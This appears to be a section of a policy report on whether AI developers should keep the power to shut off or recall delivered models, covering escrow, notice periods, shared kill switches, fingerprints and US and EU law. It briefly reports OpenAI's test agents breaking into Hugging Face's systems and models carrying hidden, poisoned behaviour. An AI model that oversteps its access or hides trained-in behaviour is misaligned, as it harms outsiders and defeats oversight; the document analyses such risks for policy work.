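Chinese developers publish many of the most widely used open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. The highest-ranked American open model came tenth in the most recent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

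Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies' stated reasons were cost, ease of customisation and good performance. Fear of being cut off by an American developer was not among them. Customisation depends partly on having the weights, so the companies did value control over the model, but they seem to have wanted it so they could adapt the model and keep costs down.

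Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had used 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. Both companies told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba has gained a prominent user in Airbnb but earns no revenue from the company and has no power over it.

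The third company, Anysphere, built the main model of its Cursor coding tool on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent programmer identified Moonshot's model. A developer whose model is built into another company's product may not even get credit for it unless an outsider identifies it.

The chairmen fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment spread through rural America before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue that AI models will be harder to find and replace than equipment, because people rename them and build them into other products. They are probably right that models will be harder to find, but their own evidence on replacement is less alarming. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one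 model embedded in a larger system, but could end most of its other uses almost immediately.

Chinese developers also have less to gain from customers' dependence when those customers can replace a model quickly. The chairmen note that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Airbnb could still run the Qwen models it already has. Alibaba could charge for the next version, but a customer that can change models within days would pay little more than a rival's price.

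The chairmen still distrust Chinese models whose developers have given up the ability to switch them off. They accept that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but they worry about the priorities and assumptions its developers trained into it. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A developer that cannot monitor or stop a model can therefore still lose a government's business because of behaviour trained into the model, as Anthropic did when the appeals court in Washington shifted its attention from the lack of an off switch to the training of new versions.

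Armies value running AI models offline more than companies do. According to Prokerala, the committees found that one Chinese military project sought to use four domestic developers' models on an isolated network. But this is weak evidence of distrust between buyer and supplier, since Beijing already has power over those developers.

### Why most customers still rent closed models

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send the same request to many models. Traffic is a better measure of use than downloads, because one company may download a model a thousand times while another runs a single copy all day. Open models handled only about a fifth of the traffic, even though they typically reached about 90% of closed models' performance when they came out and cost 87% less to use.

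This is strong evidence against a general fear of cut-offs. Changing models on OpenRouter takes very little work, and several companies may host the same open model, so a customer that loses one host can turn to another. Most customers still paid more for a model that only its developer could authorise. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures also suggests that customers don't generally fear cut-offs. In late 2025, open models made up 11% of American businesses' use, down from 19% a year earlier, according to the survey, although Menlo invests in Anthropic and so has an interest in closed models doing well.

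Both figures are from 2025, and neither captures all the models that companies run on their own machines. For example, Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges would not appear on OpenRouter. The House investigation suggests that such use is substantial and growing, so the share of closed models is probably lower than these figures imply. Both figures also average over ordinary businesses, which have little reason to expect a cut-off.

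Suppose a closed model is worth 100 a year to a customer and costs 20, while an open one is worth 75 and costs 5 to run. The customer gains 80 from the closed model and 70 from the open one. If q is the yearly chance of a cut-off and L is what it would cost the customer, the open model is better only when q × L is more than 10.

| Customer | Loss from a cut-off (L) | Chance above which the open model is better |
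|---|---:|---:|
| Can change models within days | 5 | None; the closed model is always better |
| Needs months to replace the model | 50 | 20% a year |
| Cannot interrupt its operations | 1,000 | 1% a year |

Most of DoorDash's uses resemble the first row, and the model it would need six months to replace resembles the second. An army at war belongs in the third. The International Criminal Court's loss might have been moderate, but its chance of being cut off was unusually high.

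A customer would pay a closed developer at most q × L to remove its switch, and never more than 10, because above that price the open model would be the better choice for the customer. At a 2% yearly chance of a cut-off, the customer in the first row would pay up to 0.1, the one in the second up to 1, and the one in the third up to 10, half the model's price. A developer could therefore charge a few customers a substantial amount for giving up its shut-off power, as in the integration example, but most would pay almost nothing for it.

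A small improvement in open models would change more customers' decisions than a large increase in their fear of being cut off. If the open model's value rose from 75 to 86, it would leave the customer with 81, and every customer in the table would choose it even with no chance of a cut-off.

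## Can a developer reassure customers and still be able to recall a dangerous system?

Customers that cannot interrupt their operations, such as armies, would pay the most for a system that nobody can switch off. Some of them could also do great harm with it. If the system is faulty or the customer misuses it, a developer that has given up its off switch can't recall it, and people who had no part in the deal may suffer.

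Suppose a developer and a customer gain 20 between them if the developer gives up its power of recall. Giving it up also creates a 1% chance that other people suffer a harm of 5,000, which a recall would have prevented. The expected harm is 50, so the deal produces an expected net loss of 30. The two parties will still go ahead, because they share the 20 and the harm falls on others.

If the law made them pay for more than 40% of the harm, they would keep the recall. But they can't pay more than they own, so if they have 1,500 between them, their expected cost is at most 15, and they will still give up the recall. The calculation also assumes that a recall works. If it came so late that it prevented only 30% of the harm, giving it up would cost outsiders 15, and the deal would be worth making.

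AI systems have already harmed outsiders. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. OpenAI was running those agents itself, so it was in a position to stop them. A customer that runs its own copy of a system will usually stop it if it damages the customer's work. The customer has less reason to stop a system whose faults harm outsiders, and no reason to stop one it is deliberately misusing.

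Several arrangements let a developer give up part of its power while keeping some ability to recall the system. They differ in how well they protect the customer from hold-up and from a state that orders the developer to cut the customer off.

### Leaving a copy with a third party

In escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the software and releases it if an agreed event occurs. Escrow resembles second-sourcing, except that the second supplier stays idle until something goes wrong. Microsoft offered European governments a version of this in April 2025. It promised to store copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court ordered the company to suspend its services. It was already making such arrangements for two separately run clouds, Bleu in France and Delos in Germany.

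Escrow can substantially reduce hold-up. In the integration example, a running system was worth 100 to the customer, and a developer who could shut it off could demand 50. If the customer could get 70 from the escrowed copy, the developer could demand only 15. But this protects the customer only if the escrow terms also release the copy in a commercial dispute, and Microsoft's promise covers only suspensions that a court requires.

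The promise has gaps even as protection against a state. A president can impose sanctions without going to court first, as Trump did against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. The partners would also have to run a vast cloud service without the engineers who normally maintain it. An AI model would be easier to take over, since a partner with suitable computers needs little more than the weights. But a Swiss court could forbid the release, and the United States could threaten to sanction the partners too.

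Escrow can also defeat a justified recall. Terms that release the copy when a court suspends the service would, on a literal reading, release it even if the court acted because the service was dangerous. To prevent this, someone would have to judge why the court had acted, and the customer and the developer would probably disagree about that in the cases that matter most.

### Notice before a cut-off

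A developer can keep the ability to shut off a customer's model and promise not to use it without warning. If the customer needs six months to replace the model and is entitled to six months' notice, it risks little more than the inconvenience of switching when the developer threatens to cut it off.

American procurement law has a stronger version. According to *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's analysis of how the Pentagon acquires rights in AI systems, a standard clause in federal contracts requires a contractor to keep working during a dispute with the government. A contractor that stops work also risks a bad performance record, which agencies consult before awarding new contracts. However, the Pentagon increasingly buys AI through a more flexible kind of agreement that need not contain the clause.

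Six months' notice is too long when a system has a dangerous fault. If the fault does harm worth 10 a month to outsiders, they suffer harm worth 60 during the notice period. The contract therefore needs an exception for emergencies, but if the developer alone decides what counts as an emergency, the customer again depends on the developer's goodwill. A notice period also offers little protection against a state, which can order an immediate cut-off.

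### Letting the customer approve every change

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the program, but updates of this kind went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later gave customers more control over when they received such updates.

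The Pentagon had this kind of control over Claude Gov, since it tested and approved each model before use. Approval protects a customer well against a foreign state, because the customer can refuse a suspect version. It protects less against hold-up, because the developer can still withhold an update the customer wants.

The danger to outsiders is that the customer refuses or neglects a repair. Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry spread through that flaw to computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Each infected computer could spread the program to others, so some of the harm from an owner's delay fell on strangers.

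A customer that approves versions must also know that it is running the version it tested. It can check this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. If anyone changes a single weight, the fingerprint will almost certainly be different. Gambling regulators use this method on slot machines. A laboratory tests the software and records its fingerprint, and inspectors later compare that with the fingerprint of the software in the casino.

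Fingerprints would have dealt well with the Pentagon's first fear, that Anthropic would secretly alter a model during an operation. But they wouldn't protect it from a "poisoned" new version, which it feared later, because if the developer hid a behaviour before testing, the customer would approve a file that already contained it. The method also depends on honest inspectors. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gaming regulator, rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence.

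A fingerprint doesn't limit the price a developer can demand, but it can help with a recall. A developer that learns of a fault can use the fingerprint to tell customers exactly which file to stop using. This stops working once someone fine-tunes the model, because the new copy has a different fingerprint even if it still has the fault.

### A switch that needs several people

Cryptographers can split a key among several holders so that a chosen number of them must act together to use it. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, protects a backup of its most important key this way. Seven people each hold part of what is needed to restore the backup, and any five of those parts are enough.

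A developer could share control of its off switch in the same way. Suppose the holders decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing to a stop in a genuine emergency and a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of a stop in a genuine emergency | Chance of a stop under improper pressure |
|---|---:|---:|
| The only holder | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% |
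| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of three holders to agree to a recall is safer and more reliable than relying on a single holder. One holder who gives in to pressure can't stop the system alone, and one who is stubborn or absent can't block a recall in an emergency.

These figures assume that the holders act independently. If one government can give orders to two of the three holders, it controls the switch. The holders should therefore live under different governments, but then a recall may require agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

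Shared control also reduces hold-up, because the developer needs another party's help to carry out a threat to shut the system off. A regulator that gains nothing from a higher price has little reason to help, whereas a cloud company might want a share. If the customer's consent were also required, the developer could no longer make the threat, but the customer could veto the recall of a system it was misusing. Shared control also doesn't make it possible to recall a system on an air-gapped machine, because no remote switch can reach it.

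### Recall for listed faults only

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of two George Orwell novels from customers' Kindles because the company that had supplied them didn't have the rights. After a lawsuit, Amazon agreed to delete books from American customers' devices only if the customer consented, asked for a refund or failed to pay, if a court or regulator ordered it, or if deletion was reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network, for example from harmful code.

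The agreement stopped Amazon from deleting a book merely to get better terms, so a list like this is useful against hold-up. The agreement did not protect customers from a state, since it expressly allowed deletions that a court or regulator ordered. The last item also left much to Amazon's judgement. An AI developer would find it hard to avoid similar wording, because nobody can define every emergency in advance.

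Software can enforce a narrow list without human judgement, as the connected version of Gemini does when it loses its link. But software can check a link or a seal much more easily than it can recognise that an army is using a model unlawfully.

### The right to modify the system

A customer with the weights and the right to retrain them can repair many faults itself. In August 2025, the Pentagon set out to get such rights by publishing a guide to acquiring intellectual property in AI. Its stated objectives include "sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock", retraining models on new data, and letting other companies modify them. Trope counted nine references to retraining in 15 pages.

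The Pentagon had learned from its aircraft that it could remain dependent on suppliers after a purchase. A 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Air Force wanted the option of maintaining its C-17 transport planes at government depots but lacked the rights to the necessary technical data. Some suppliers refused to provide the data. The auditors advised settling such rights early in the purchase, when the government has the most leverage, which is consistent with the theory of hold-up.

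Modification rights protect a customer well against both threats. The customer can keep the old model useful for longer, which reduces what the developer can charge for the next one. A foreign government also gains nothing by pressuring the developer, because the customer no longer needs the developer for repairs. If the customer is a state, though, the developer has given it in advance rights that it might otherwise have had to demand.

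The same rights let the customer remove safeguards by retraining the system. According to the Pentagon's guide, a model's weights determine the ability to "modify the model's behavior". Trope gives the example of the Pentagon retraining an aerial reconnaissance system to choose targets for an armed drone, perhaps in violation of a contract restriction. He argues that the guide fails to address the main question of who controls the retraining, and expects many developers to refuse to bid if the Pentagon insists on retraining systems however it likes. Others might charge a large premium. This arrangement is the riskiest for outsiders because it removes both the developer's ability to recall the system and any assurance about how the retrained system will behave.

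### What the law requires in late 2026

The laws of the European Union, California and New York deal mostly with reporting. They don't require developers to keep a remote off switch for every model they deliver.

| Rules | In force? | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | Without undue delay | The European Commission may request a recall |
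| EU, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually 15 days | People overseeing the system must be able to stop it; the developer must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
| California | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No duty |
| New York | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No duty |

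The EU's AI Act exempts developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence from some duties to document the model. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, which it presumes above a certain amount of training computation. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents, even though it can't see who is using copies of the model. The Commission can also ask the developer to recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring the request. The developer could stop offering the model for download, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already have.

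The act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closer to requiring an off switch. But the people who must be able to stop the system normally work for the customer, so the developer can't use their stop button for hold-up. The act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system, so a developer without remote access could perhaps comply by telling its customers to stop using it.

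The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those inside other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. None of this applies to systems that customers use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

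In California and New York, a developer's duty to report an incident depends on what it knows. California gives a developer 15 days to report after it discovers the incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York gives it 72 hours after it concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A developer that can't see the copies it has delivered will therefore have less to report, and neither law requires it to monitor them.

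New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, went further in her memorandum on signing the original law. It allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in its report if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text doesn't repeat this, but a developer could hardly report more than it knows.

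Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A loss of control that kills or injures someone is a separate ground for a report, so an accident with a military model might still count, but the developer could report it only after hearing about it.

A developer can create a stricter duty for itself through its safety framework. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework that covers their response to serious incidents, and to follow it. If a framework promised that the company would shut down any dangerous model, delivering a copy that it couldn't shut down might break the law. New York's penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so the first fine would be at most a thousandth of the damage. In the opening example,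 the two parties would keep the recall only if they expected to pay for at least 40% of the harm.

Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 federal draft that closely follows the state laws but raises the question of whether Congress should override them.

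### Proposals for a compulsory switch

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, though only the copies under their own control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he asked experts to consider an off switch, and on November 18 he published recommendations that would let the state shut down AI agents in an emergency. Newsweek reported that the plan describes several layers of intervention and that most incident reports would be due within 48 hours. New York may also look into an off switch, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

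The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026. It would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after catastrophic harm, and defying an emergency order would cost a developer up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

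A developer can't carry out such an order on an air-gapped copy or on weights that strangers have downloaded, so a law of this kind must exempt those copies or in effect forbid developers to deliver them. If every American developer had to keep a shutdown switch, none would lose a sale to an American rival that offered to remove it. But foreign customers would know that an American department could order the shutdown, which many of them already fear, and some would turn to open models or to suppliers elsewhere.

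### Does being unable to recall a system reduce liability?

Giving up control of a system helps a developer most against claims that depend on what it knew or controlled after delivery. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update it supplied, or from its failure to supply a safety update within its control. A developer that can no longer update a model is therefore safer from claims about later faults, but it remains liable for any defect the model had on delivery.

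American courts generally don't make a manufacturer recall a product unless a statute or regulator requires it. They may expect the manufacturer to warn users about a danger it discovers later, if it can identify those users. A developer can warn an army that uses its system, but it can't contact everyone who has downloaded its weights. An injured person might also argue that a reasonable developer would have built in an off switch. Being unable to turn the system off is no defence to this claim, because the claim is about the developer's decision to leave out the switch. The injured person would still have to show that a switch was practical and would have prevented the harm.

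A military customer's requirements can protect the developer from liability. In 1988, in a case about the escape hatch of a Marine helicopter, the US Supreme Court limited the liability of military contractors for design defects. The limit applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A developer whose customer insisted in writing on a system without outside access would probably be safer from liability than one that removed that access to win the sale.

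If a developer keeps a switch, learns of a danger and does nothing, an injured person can argue that it could have acted, much as prosecutors pointed to the website that Tornado Cash's programmers still controlled. This legal risk can give a developer a reason to remove a switch that outsiders would want it to keep.
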